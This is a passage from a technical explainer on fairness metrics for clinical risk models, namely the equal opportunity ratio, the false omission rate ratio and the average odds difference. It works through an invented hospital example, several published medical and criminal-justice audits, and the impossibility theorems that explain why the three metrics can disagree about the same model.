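| Black and white patients | 0.67–0.71 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients | 0.75–0.80 | 0.66–0.75 |
| Three age groups | 0.75–0.82 | 0.17–0.33 |

Nearly all of these are below 0.80. The gap is largest for age, where the logistic regression model identified long-staying patients in one group only about a sixth as often as in another. Patients over 55 had the highest TPR.

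A reader who sees a ratio of 0.70 for race might assume that the dropout model overlooks Black patients. It is the other way round. For logistic regression, the published TPR gap is 24.9 percentage points and the ratio is 0.697. Since the ratio gap is the difference divided by the larger rate, the larger rate must be about 0.249/0.303, or 82%. The same calculation for false alarms uses a gap of 29.7 points and a ratio of 0.544:

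| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| TPR (flagged among those who dropped out) | about 82% | about 57% |
| FPR (flagged among those who did not) | about 65% | about 35% |

The equal opportunity ratio is about 1.44 with Black patients as the comparison group, because the model misses 18% of Black patients who drop out, compared with 43% of white patients. The ratio alone can make the model seem to serve Black patients better, because it does not account for the model wrongly flagging nearly two-thirds of the Black patients who do not drop out. The model flags Black patients more often in general, which gives an average odds difference of about +0.27. Wrongly flagged patients may still welcome a reminder call, but not closer supervision or a reputation for unreliability.

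The ratio also does not show how a model reached equality. Setting a separate decision threshold for each race raised the dropout ratio to at least 0.98 for three of the four model types. The study found that this method often narrowed gaps between groups by worsening the TPR and the FPR in every group.

### Cases that were never recorded

The TPR is calculated only from patients whose records show the outcome. Yeh, Lee and colleagues took deaths from one health system's records and acknowledge that they probably missed patients who died elsewhere. If patients in one group more often die or seek care outside the system, the calculation will omit some of the model's failures in that group.

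The definition of the outcome can have a similar effect. In the opioid-treatment study, patients who stopped attending counted as early dropouts, but those who were expelled for breaking clinic rules or went to prison did not. These patients also left treatment, but the TPR excludes them, so it misses many departures in groups where expulsion or imprisonment is common. Differences in what patients tell their doctors also matter. Barr and colleagues give the example that men tend to underreport pain compared with women, so for men, the TPR of a model that predicts severe pain could cover only those who reported it.

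In the invented example, suppose that 100 of the 800 comparison patients recorded as free of the outcome actually have it but were never diagnosed, and that the model flagged 30 of them. The comparison group's true TPR is then (140 + 30)/(200 + 100), or 57%, instead of 70%. If the reference group's records are complete, the true equal opportunity ratio is 0.71, which is below the four-fifths limit, but the hospital still calculates 0.875. The hospital would also count the 30 correct flags as false alarms.

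## False omission rate ratio

A patient whom the model has not flagged may ask how often that result is wrong for people like her. The false omission rate (FOR) of her group answers this question, and the false omission rate ratio compares the answers for two groups:

False omission rate ratio = FOR(comparison) / FOR(reference)

In the invented example, 60 of the 700 unflagged comparison patients and 200 of the 8,300 unflagged reference patients have the outcome. The FORs are 0.0857 and 0.0241, so the ratio is 3.56. The target is 1, and a value above 1 means that unflagged patients are more likely to have the outcome in the comparison group than in the reference group.

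Equal FORs also mean equal negative predictive values (NPVs), which Matos and colleagues list as negative predictive value parity. Software packages offer both differences and ratios. For example, CVS Health's *langfair.metrics.classification.metrics.false_omission.FalseOmissionRateParity* returns the difference unless the user asks for the ratio. AIF360 also has an "average predictive value difference", which averages the signed gaps in positive predictive value (PPV) and FOR. A lower PPV and a higher FOR are both bad for the comparison group, but the gaps have opposite signs, so they can cancel, as the two gaps in average odds difference can.

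### One numerator, several denominators

The FOR and the missed-case rate count the same missed patients but, as the ADNEX figures showed, divide them by different totals. Other denominators also turn up in definitions, sometimes by accident, and each gives a different ratio for the invented model:

| Missed patients as a share of | Reference group | Comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome (missed-case rate) | 200/1,000 = 20% | 60/200 = 30% | 1.5 |
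| Patients without a flag (FOR) | 200/8,300 = 2.4% | 60/700 = 8.6% | 3.56 |
| Patients without the outcome | 200/9,000 = 2.2% | 60/800 = 7.5% | 3.38 |
| All patients in the group | 200/10,000 = 2% | 60/1,000 = 6% | 3 |

IBM's *False omission rate difference evaluation metric* defines the FOR as false negatives as "a percentage of all transactions with a negative outcome". "Negative outcome" could mean a negative prediction, which is correct, or a truly negative case, which gives the third row. The page's calculation uses false and true negatives, which supports the correct reading. A University of Washington course page describes the false negative rate as "the fraction of examples predicted negative but assigned a positive true label", which could easily be mistaken for a definition of the FOR. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* divides false negatives by the whole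 group, as in the bottom row, and calls the result the false negative rate. Oracle's *Fairness Metrics* defines FOR parity clearly, as groups having an equal probability of a positive true label when their prediction is negative.

Confusing the false omission rate with the false negative rate can make a model look much more sensitive than it is. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict the Risk*, a 2026 study of opioid use disorder, reports an NPV of 99.8% and calls it consistent with a "low false negative rate". The model flagged the 6,696 patients with the highest scores, about 11% of the validation sample, and 3.26% of them, or about 218 people, developed the disorder. But so did 0.2% of the roughly 54,000 unflagged patients, or about 108 people, so the model missed around a third of all cases. The NPV was high mainly because the disorder was rare. A model that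 flagged nobody would have had an NPV of about 99.5%.

### How the base rate enters

The exact relationship between the FOR and the base rate is easiest to see in odds. The odds of an unflagged patient having the outcome are FOR/(1 − FOR), which equals FN/TN. Each of these counts is a rate multiplied by a number of patients:

FN = missed-case rate × patients with the outcome

TN = true negative rate × patients without the outcome

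Dividing the upper line by the lower gives

FOR/(1 − FOR) = (missed-case rate / true negative rate) × (base rate / (1 − base rate))

The fraction in the first brackets is the negative likelihood ratio, which doctors use to update the odds of a disease after a negative test. It is 0 for a test that never misses a case and 1 for a test whose negative result does not change those odds. The fraction in the second brackets is the odds of the outcome before considering the model's output.

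| | Reference group | Comparison group | Comparison / reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.20/0.90 = 0.222 | 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 | 1.69 |
| Odds of the base rate | 1,000/9,000 = 0.111 | 200/800 = 0.250 | 2.25 |
| Odds of the FOR | 200/8,100 = 0.0247 | 60/640 = 0.0938 | 3.80 |

The factors 1.69 and 2.25 multiply to 3.80, which is a ratio of odds. It is slightly larger than the FOR ratio of 3.56 because odds grow faster than probabilities, but the two ratios are almost equal when both FORs are small.

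In this example, the difference in disease frequency contributes more to the gap than the difference in the model's accuracy. If the comparison group had the reference group's true positive and false positive rates, its FOR would still be 5.3%, and the ratio would be 2.18. With the comparison group's false positive rate left at 20%, the model would have to miss only 7.9% of that group's cases, instead of 30%, to bring the ratio down to 1. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proves a similar conflict between equal PPVs and equal error rates when base rates differ.

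A model that flags nobody has a missed-case rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 1. Its negative likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and its FOR equals the base rate. A model that flags patients at random also has an FOR equal to the base rate, on average. For the invented hospital, either model would have a false omission rate ratio of about 2, the ratio of the base rates. The hospital's actual model has a ratio of 3.56, so by this metric it is less fair than either of these useless models.

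Yet in both groups, a missing flag is more reassuring with the actual model than when nobody is flagged. The FOR falls from 10% to 2.4% in the reference group and from 20% to 8.6% in the comparison group. It falls by more percentage points in the comparison group (11.4 against 7.6) but by a smaller proportion (57% against 76%), and only the proportional falls affect the ratio.

### Very small rates and rounded predictive values

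Like the ratio of missed-case rates, the false omission rate ratio can make a gap of little practical importance look large. False omission rates of 0.2% and 0.1% give a ratio of 2, but the difference is one extra missed case per 1,000 unflagged patients.

Comparing NPVs has the opposite fault. The invented model's NPVs of 91.4% and 97.6% give a ratio of 0.94, which looks close to parity. *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, a 2026 study of hospital discharge summaries, divided the lowest group's value by the highest for several metrics, including predictive values, and accepted results between 0.80 and 1.25. When every group has an NPV of at least 80%, this ratio cannot fall below 0.80. With a reference NPV of 97.6%, a comparison NPV of 78.1% would pass, even though unflagged patients in the comparison group would be nine times as likely to have the outcome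 as those in the reference group.

Rounding the NPV can hide a large gap between groups. If a paper reports an NPV of 0.99 for both groups, each FOR could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the ratio could be as low as a third or as high as 3. If it reports 1.00 for both, the ratio could be almost anything. Readers need the counts, or at least the FORs to two significant figures.

### Programmes that offer help

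The FOR matters most when flagged patients get help and unflagged patients get none. In *Aequitas*, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) present an open-source toolkit for auditing models. They advise users to compare false positives if the intervention is expensive or could hurt people. If it mainly helps people, they advise comparing false negatives, through the FOR, the missed-case rate or both. They worked with policymakers to turn this advice into a decision tree because early users complained that nothing connected the many metrics to their problem. The toolkit uses the largest group as the reference by default, and the example in DSSG's *Welcome to Aequitas* applies a fairness threshold of 0.8 to metrics including the FOR.

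Saleiro and colleagues tried the toolkit on a city programme that could offer preventive help to 150 of the roughly 400,000 people who had repeatedly come into contact with the criminal justice system. They considered the missed-case rate unsuitable for such a small programme and compared FORs instead. The FOR was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, and they counted this ratio of 1.6 among the model's apparent biases.

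Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, took the opposite view of the metric. They evidently describe the same programme, at the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, and two of them had also worked on the Aequitas paper. They argue that comparing FORs is meaningless in such a small programme because each group's FOR will be almost identical to its base rate.

In their data, 18,374 of 415,614 people (4.42%) had a new case or jail booking within six months. The model picked 150 people, 109 of them correctly, which left an FOR of 18,265/415,464, or 4.40%. Even 150 correct picks would have lowered it only to 4.39%. The model selected 0.055% of African Americans, so their FOR could be at most about 0.05 percentage points below their base rate. The ratio of 1.6 therefore reflects almost entirely how often people in each group returned to the justice system, rather than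 whom the model chose.

Rodolfa and colleagues compared true positive rates instead. These were below 1% in every group, but they showed, as the FOR could not have, that the model under-selected Hispanic people relative to how many of them returned.

Their objection weakens as a programme grows. If the programme can help as many people as there are cases, a good model can bring the FOR close to 0, and differences in accuracy between groups then have a large effect on the ratio. The base rate also arguably belongs in the comparison. If the model misses the same share of cases in two groups but one group has twice as many cases per head, that group has twice as many people per head who go without the help they need. In response to this concern, Rodolfa and colleagues offered the City Attorney's Office an option that gave groups with higher base rates proportionally higher true positive rates.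 An evaluator who uses the false omission rate ratio can report the negative likelihood ratios and base rates next to it, so that readers can see which is responsible for the gap.

### Clinical audits

Clinical audits rarely use the FOR or NPV as their main measure of fairness. *Low-cost and scalable machine learning model for identifying children and adolescents*, a 2025 study of oral health in Portugal, used Aequitas but compared true positive rates, because the planned programme could reach only a small fraction of students. *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*, a 2026 Dutch study of hospital admissions, measured undertreatment of minority groups by the missed-case rate. Gou and colleagues calculated the NPV as one of seven metrics but prioritised the missed-case rate. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* (2025) treats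 equal NPVs as only half of predictive parity, which also requires equal PPVs. Matos and colleagues find NPV parity easy to interpret but advise against using it alone, because it depends on the threshold.

The main exception is a model from a University of Chicago HIV clinic that predicts, at each appointment, whether the patient will drop out of care. The clinic could offer extra support for about 10% of appointments, so the model flags the 10% with the highest risk. Saleiro and colleagues audited an early version and compared it with rules meant to imitate a clinician's judgement:

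| Groups compared | FORs, model | Ratio | FORs, clinicians' rules | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American / white | 7.2% / 8.6% | 0.84 | 7.7% / 10.7% | 0.72 |
| Women / men | 5.7% / 8.9% | 0.64 | 6.4% / 10% | 0.64 |

Unflagged white patients dropped out more often than unflagged African American patients, and unflagged men more often than unflagged women. Saleiro and colleagues conclude that the biases are much more pronounced under the clinicians' rules. That is true of race, but the ratio for sex is the same under the rules and the model, because the model lowered the FOR for women and men by about the same proportion.

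Ramachandran, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Analytics for Retention in Care in an Urban HIV Clinic*, published a later version based on 713 patients and 11,445 visits. They chose the FOR because a patient whom the model misses loses the chance of help with problems such as transport. They treated a ratio of Black to white patients' FORs outside 0.9 to 1.1 as a disparity, which is a stricter limit than the four-fifths rule. The new model's average FORs were 26% for Black patients and 31% for white patients, compared with 27% and 32% for an older model. Both pairs give a ratio of 0.84, so the new model was no fairer than the old one by this measure.

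These FORs cannot be right as the paper defines them. Only 8% to 12% of appointments had no adequate follow-up. Even if every flag were wrong, at most 12 out of every 90 unflagged appointments, or 13%, could belong to patients who dropped out. The FOR for White patients might be higher, but Black patients made up 82% of the clinic's patients, so their FOR could not be twice the overall maximum. With a base rate of 10% and the reported PPV of 24.5%, the overall FOR should be about 8%, consistent with the earlier audit. Ramachandran and colleagues also warn that the ratio is unstable because the model flags only about 120 appointments a year across all racial groups. Choosing models with a smaller disparity lowered the average PPV by 18%.

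*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence, although it reports NPVs and does not calculate the false omission rate ratio. Its models predicted whether cancer would return within three years of surgery in 4,230 patients in Southern California. The study used a low decision threshold of 5% because a missed recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. The table shows the results for a model that did not use race or ethnicity as a predictor. The last two columns divide each group's negative likelihood ratio and base-rate odds by those of white patients.

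| Group | NPV | FOR | FOR ratio | Negative likelihood ratio, relative | Base-rate odds, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white (reference) | 98.8% | 1.2% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hispanic | 93.6% | 6.4% | 5.3 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Black | 95.6% | 4.4% | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 96.0% | 4.0% | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Among patients the model did not flag, Hispanic patients were more than five times as likely as white patients to have a recurrence, although the two groups' NPVs differ by only about five percentage points. Recurrence was only moderately more common among Hispanic patients (13.0% against 9.5%), which explains little of the difference in risk. The model also missed 12.0% of Hispanic patients' recurrences, compared with 3.1% of white patients' recurrences. The exact ratio is uncertain because the model missed only about seven recurrences among white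 patients, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two NPVs do not overlap.

When Khor and colleagues added race and ethnicity as a predictor, the FOR ratio for Hispanic patients fell from 5.3 to 2.5. Hispanic patients gained little, since their FOR fell only from 6.4% to 6.1%. The ratio halved because the FOR for white patients doubled, from 1.2% to 2.4%.

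## How the three metrics can disagree about the same model

The three metrics give very different results for the invented hospital's model:

| Metric | Value | Usual tolerance | Result | What the value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average odds difference | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | Pass | If half of each group had the outcome, the model would flag 45% of both groups |
| Equal opportunity ratio | 0.875 | 0.80 to 1.25 | Pass | The model finds 70% of comparison patients with the outcome and 80% of reference patients with it |
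| False omission rate ratio | 3.56 | 0.80 to 1.25 | Fail | 8.6% of unflagged comparison patients have the outcome, against 2.4% of unflagged reference patients |

All three values are correct. The equal opportunity ratio covers only the 1,200 patients with the outcome, and the false omission rate ratio covers only the 9,000 without a flag. Only the 260 missed patients are in both sets. Average odds difference uses all 11,000 patients but gives equal weight to those with the outcome and those without it, regardless of their numbers. An auditor who chose one metric in advance could therefore report perfect parity, a tolerable gap or a severe disparity, depending on the metric.

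Each group has three independent rates: the base rate, the TPR and the FPR. Average odds difference and the equal opportunity ratio do not depend on the base rate, whereas the false omission rate ratio depends on all three. Some disagreements occur because TPR and FPR gaps between groups have opposite signs and cancel in the average odds difference, but the base rate explains many of the others.

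### Why the three targets conflict

If the equal opportunity ratio is 1, the TPR gap is zero, so the average odds difference is 0 only if the FPR gap is also zero. A model that meets both conditions satisfies equalized odds.

As the previous section showed, a group's FOR odds are its negative likelihood ratio multiplied by its base-rate odds. Equal TPRs and FPRs make the negative likelihood ratios equal, so they cancel in the ratio of the two groups' FOR odds:

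ratio of FOR odds = ratio of base-rate odds

Two groups have equal FORs only if they have equal FOR odds, so the false omission rate ratio can be 1 only if the base rates are equal. The exception is a model that misses no cases, because the FOR is then 0 in both groups whatever their base rates. (Strictly, the ratio is then 0/0 and has no value, but the FORs are equal. A perverse model that flags every healthy patient is another exception, since all its unflagged patients have the outcome.)

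A model can miss very few cases and still have an FOR ratio far from 1. Suppose the invented model missed only one case in 1,000 in each group and kept an FPR of 10% in both. The FORs would be about 0.012% and 0.028%, a trivial difference, but their ratio would still be 2.25, the ratio of the two groups' base-rate odds.

The equal opportunity ratio and the false omission rate ratio can both reach their targets when the average odds difference does not. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics: A Comparative Analysis*, show that groups with different base rates can have equal TPRs and equal NPVs, but only if their true negative rates differ. The required difference can be too large to be practical. With the invented base rates, the comparison group's true negative rate would have to be 2.25 times the reference group's. No rate can exceed 100%, so the reference group's could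 be at most 44%, and the model would give false alarms to at least 56% of healthy reference patients.

An average odds difference of 0 is also hard to combine with equal FORs. If the reference group kept its TPR of 80% and FPR of 10%, the model would have to be much more accurate for the comparison group, detecting about 90% of its cases with almost no false positives. The equal opportunity ratio would then be about 1.125.

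### The published impossibility results

Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* proves the corresponding result for flagged people, using the PPV instead of the FOR:

FPR = [base rate/(1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The same relationship holds for the PPV as for the FOR, with the outcome and its absence swapped. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their FPRs and TPRs cannot both be equal unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives.

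Chouldechova applied the equation to COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the score's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. Both were right about the data, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The base-rate odds were therefore about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, and with equal PPVs, the FPR divided by the TPR had to be higher by the same factor.

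Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a version of this result for predicted probabilities, which needs no decision threshold. Unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score that is calibrated within each group cannot have the same average in both groups among people with the outcome and also among people without it.

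Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. That average also combines the average score *a* of people with the outcome and the average score *b* of people without it, in proportion to their numbers. If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

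difference in base rates = difference in base rates × (*a* − *b*)

When the base rates differ, *a* − *b* must therefore be 1, so everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. For example, suppose the base rates are 10% and 20%, and the average score in both groups is 60% for patients with the outcome and 10% for the rest. The groups' overall average scores would be 15% and 20%, a gap of 5 points, but calibration requires a gap of 10 points.

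Adding more metrics doesn't remove the problem. Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem concerns criteria that compare the average of some function of people's features between two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of such criteria and still violate another one, even when base rates are equal. This is a good reason not to treat passing a list of metrics as proof that a model is fair. It is a weaker criticism of a clinical model, because under the theorem any difference between the groups can be a violation, even a harmless one such as a difference in average age.

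### Is approximate parity enough?

These theorems mostly concern exact equality, which nobody expects from real data. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small gaps and searched a grid of possible rates for combinations in which two groups had similar FPRs, missed-case rates and PPVs. Raising the permitted gap from 0 to 10 percentage points increased the number of acceptable combinations from 3,640 to 199,314. With a permitted gap of 5 points, many combinations remained as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points.

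There were fewer options when the outcome was rare, as many medical outcomes are. Base rates of 10% and 20%, as in the invented example, left fewer options than base rates of 40% and 50%, although both pairs differ by 10 points.

Bell and colleagues then looked for acceptable selections in five real datasets. In a dataset of loans in Taiwan, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, they found one at every selection size they tried. In a Bangladeshi dataset, where 90% of women and 45% of men had diabetes, they found one only when selecting 5% to 10% of patients. They found none in the results of a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in towns.

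The experiment is limited because its search program had access to the true outcomes when it chose whom to select. Bell and colleagues reason that some function could reproduce any such selection, but a model that has to predict the outcomes from a patient's records may be unable to do so. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) nevertheless adopts their conclusion that impossibility results often overstate the practical trade-offs.

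Whether the conclusion extends to the false omission rate (FOR) depends on whether the evaluator compares groups by difference or by ratio. With equal error rates, the invented groups' FORs of 2.4% and 5.3% would pass a 5-percentage-point limit on the difference, but their ratio of 2.18 would fail the four-fifths rule. Bell and colleagues set their limits on differences, whereas *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), which proves further impossibility results, compares groups' risks by their ratio.

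The invented model could still pass on all three metrics under the usual tolerances. If it detected 89% of the comparison group's cases with an FPR of 10%, the average odds difference would be +0.045, the equal opportunity ratio 1.11 and the false omission rate ratio 1.23. The model would miss 11% of cases in the comparison group and 20% in the reference group, a ratio of 0.55, which patients in the reference group could reasonably call unfair.

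Another possible way out is to change the base rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who adjust their behaviour to the rewards or penalties that a classification brings. An institution can first equalise the error rates and then adjust the consequences for each group until both groups behave alike, which makes the base rates equal. The drawback is that the same classification may carry different consequences in different groups. This approach might conceivably work for predicting missed appointments, but not for predicting cancer, because incentives do not change whether a patient has a tumour.

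Penn and Patty also describe work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar that reconciles calibration with equal error rates by requiring calibration only of the scores and equal error rates only of the resulting decisions. This doesn't make the three metrics agree, because decisions with equal error rates still have unequal false omission rates when base rates differ and the model misses some cases.

### A cancer model that passed its fairness checks

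*Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* (Ganta, Kia and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that predicts whether a patient with cancer will die within 180 days. The Mount Sinai Health System in New York planned to use the model to prompt serious illness conversations, in which clinicians ask patients about their values and goals for care. Clinicians often overestimate how long patients will live, and most racial and ethnic minority patients with cancer die without a documented serious illness conversation.

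The researchers studied patients from the health system's cancer registry with a diagnosis recorded between 2016 and 2021. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 70% of the data and tested it on the remaining 43,274 patients, of whom 11.1% died. The model used 35 variables, such as albumin level and number of hospital admissions, but not race. Its sensitivity and specificity were both 71%, and 23% of flagged patients died. For patients who died, the researchers used data from the last 30 days of life to make them easier to distinguish from survivors. The model may therefore perform worse when death is several months away.

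The fairness check compared four racial categories in pairs: Asian, Black, White, and other or unknown. For each pair, Ganta and colleagues calculated ratios of TPRs, FPRs and flag rates. Clinical leaders had agreed in advance to treat any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as evidence of no racial bias, and all six pairs passed on every metric. With a stricter range of 0.90 to 1.11, the comparison of Black and White patients failed on FPRs and flag rates but passed on TPRs, the equal opportunity metric.

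Ganta and colleagues prioritized equal opportunity over equalized odds because a missed patient may lose the chance of important end-of-life care, while a false alarm leads only to a conversation, which is unlikely to cause harm. They did not calculate the average odds difference or the false omission rate ratio, but their published rates are enough to estimate both. The false omission rates and likelihood ratios below are approximate because the published sensitivities and specificities are rounded to two decimal places.

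| | Black patients | White patients | Black / White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the test set | 8,180 | 22,580 | |
| Deaths (base rate) | 1,209 (14.8%) | 2,268 (10.0%) | 1.47 |
| TPR | 72% | 70% | 1.03 |
| FPR | 32% | 28% | 1.14 |
| FOR | 6.7% | 4.4% | 1.5 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Base-rate odds | 0.173 | 0.112 | 1.55 |

For Black patients, a TPR of 72% means the model missed about 339 of the 1,209 deaths. A specificity of 68% means it correctly left about 4,740 of the 6,971 survivors unflagged. The FOR is therefore about 339/5,079, or 6.7%. The same calculation for White patients gives 680/15,305, or 4.4%.

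With Black patients as the comparison group, the average odds difference is ½ × (0.04 + 0.02) = 0.03 and the equal opportunity ratio is about 1.03, both close to their targets. The false omission rate ratio is about 1.5, which would fall outside the tolerance the clinical leaders chose. Rounding cannot explain this, since the unrounded sensitivities and specificities would give a ratio of at least 1.4.

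Unflagged Black patients died more often because Black patients in general died more often. The model's accuracy explains almost none of this gap. The negative likelihood ratios are nearly identical, so the absence of a flag lowers the odds of death by about the same factor in both groups.

The model does well if fairness means that dying patients have the same chance of a prompt whatever their race, but not if it means that unflagged patients of each race are equally likely to die. About 67 of every 1,000 unflagged Black patients died within 180 days, compared with about 44 of every 1,000 unflagged White patients. Ganta and colleagues argue that missed deaths matter more than false alarms, which supports looking at both measures of fairness. To make the FORs equal at the same FPR, the model would have to flag about 82% of the Black patients who died, instead of 72%.

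The published ratios for Black and White patients also seem to be inverted. The table lists an equal opportunity ratio of 0.96 for "Black compared with White", which would normally mean the Black rate divided by the White rate. But 0.72/0.70 is 1.03, and only the inverse, 0.70/0.72 = 0.97, is close to the published figure. The FPR and flag-rate ratios in that row, 0.87 and 0.86, also fit White divided by Black, but the ratios in the row comparing Black patients with the other or unknown category fit Black divided by other. The inversion doesn't affect the results of the check, because the tolerance is symmetrical. But a reader who takes 0.96 at face value would conclude that the model finds a smaller share of deaths among Black patients, when it finds a slightly larger share.

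### Swapping the positive label

The choice of which outcome counts as positive, which AIF360's "favorable" label can easily reverse, also affects the result. If the invented hospital's analyst treats the absence of the outcome as positive, specificity takes the place of the TPR, and the missed-case rate takes the place of the FPR. Each metric changes differently:

- Both gaps in the average odds difference change sign, so the metric changes sign but not size.
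- The equal opportunity ratio becomes the ratio of specificities, which is 0.80/0.90 = 0.89.
- The false omission rate ratio becomes the ratio of false discovery rates. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged patients who do not have the outcome, or one minus the PPV. The ratio is (160/300)/(900/1,700) = 1.01.

| | Outcome as positive | No outcome as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Invented model: average odds difference | 0 | 0 |
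| Invented model: equal opportunity ratio | 0.875 | 0.89 |
| Invented model: false omission rate ratio | 3.56 | 1.01 |
| Mount Sinai model: average odds difference | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Mount Sinai model: equal opportunity ratio | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Mount Sinai model: false omission rate ratio | 1.5 | 0.92 |

Once the positive and negative outcomes are swapped, both models pass on all three metrics, although their predictions are unchanged. The calculation no longer includes the disparity among unflagged patients. A published false omission rate ratio therefore cannot be interpreted unless the paper states which outcome is positive.

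### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, use the swapped labels deliberately. They trained neural networks on three large collections of chest X-rays, and on all three combined, 707,626 images in total. They then evaluated the label "no finding", which means that the image shows none of the listed diseases. Since "positive" here means healthy, their rates need translating:

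| Rate for "no finding" | Usual clinical name |
|---|---|
| False positive rate (the study's "underdiagnosis rate") | Missed-case rate, or 1 − TPR |
| False negative rate (the study's "overdiagnosis rate") | False positive rate |
| False discovery rate | False omission rate |

In the MIMIC-CXR collection, from a Boston hospital, the model missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Groups with more missed disease also tended to have fewer false alarms. Their TPR and FPR were therefore both lower, which makes the equal opportunity ratio less than 1 and the average odds difference negative.

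The false omission rate, by contrast, was lower for women than for men and for young patients than for old ones, meaning that those the model declared healthy were less likely to be ill. The false omission rate ratio therefore makes the model appear to favour some of the groups in which it missed the largest share of disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute this to prevalence, since far fewer of the youngest patients were ill. They argue that missed-case rates should still be equal across groups, because a low disease rate in a group does not help the members whose disease the model misses.

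Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, question whether the study can show that the models are biased. When disease frequency and age differ between groups, a single threshold can be expected to shift the TPR and FPR together, as happened in the study. In Stanford's CheXpert dataset, 7% of white women over 40 had no finding, compared with 15% of those under 40. For Black women, the figures were 9% and 21%.

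On these figures, the false omission rate (FOR) can also favour younger women, because their odds of disease are lower. Among white women, the odds were 93/7, or 13.3, in the older group and 85/15, or 5.7, in the younger. The negative likelihood ratio would have to be about 2.3 times as high for the younger women as for the older women for the two groups to have the same FOR.

Bernhardt and colleagues' more serious objection is that the labels may be biased. If doctors had underdiagnosed some groups, both the training data and the test data would label some sick patients in those groups as healthy. A model that reproduced the doctors' mistakes could then look fair, while a model that correctly detected the disease would appear to make errors. The labels were also noisy because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge both problems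 but think the models probably amplify existing bias. The disagreement between the metrics cannot settle this, because all of them use the same labels.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports the inverse pattern in another model, which was trained on both images and text. Its missed-case rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20%.

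### Patterns of disagreement

The table shows the effect of common differences between groups on the three metrics. Unless stated otherwise, both groups have a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 10% and a base rate of 10%.

| Comparison group | Average odds difference | Equal opportunity ratio | False omission rate ratio | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 70%, FPR 20% | 0 | 0.875 | 1.66 | The model separates sick from healthy patients less well in this group, perhaps because it learned from too few of them |
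| Base rate 20% | 0 | 1 | 2.18 | The outcome is more common, as among Black patients in the Mount Sinai study |
| TPR 96%, against 98% in the reference group | −0.01 | 0.98 | 2.0 | A very sensitive model misses twice the share of cases, though still few |
| FPR 30% | +0.10 | 1 | 1.28 | Healthy patients in this group resemble sick ones, for example because of another illness |
| TPR 90%, FPR 20% | +0.10 | 1.125 | 0.57 | The model gives higher scores to sick and healthy patients alike |
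| TPR 70%, FPR 5%, base rate 5% | −0.08 | 0.875 | 0.68 | The model gives lower scores to the whole group, and the outcome is rarer, as among younger patients in the chest X-ray study |

The second and third rows look almost the same on all three metrics, but only the third involves a difference in the model's accuracy. Readers need the base rates and missed-case rates to tell them apart.

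## What differences in disease frequency do to each metric

Unlike the false omission rate (FOR), the TPR and FPR do not have the base rate in their formulas. A disease could in principle be twice as common in one group as in another while both rates stayed the same, as the previous section's table of patterns assumed. This seldom happens in real groups, because a group with more disease usually also has more patients at very high risk, and a model finds those patients easily.

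### Accurate risks, unequal error rates

Suppose a second model sorts patients into three risk levels, and its predicted risks are exactly right in both groups. Each group has 1,000 patients, and the decision threshold is 10%.

| Risk | Flag | Reference patients | of whom with the outcome | Comparison patients | of whom with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | No | 750 | 30 | 500 | 20 |
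| 20% | Yes | 200 | 40 | 300 | 60 |
| 60% | Yes | 50 | 30 | 200 | 120 |
| All | | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |

The base rates are 10% and 20%, as at the invented hospital. The next table gives the error rates and shows the effect of raising the threshold to 30%, so that the model flags only patients at the 60% level.

| | Threshold 10%: reference | Threshold 10%: comparison | Threshold 30%: reference | Threshold 30%: comparison |
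|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 70% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
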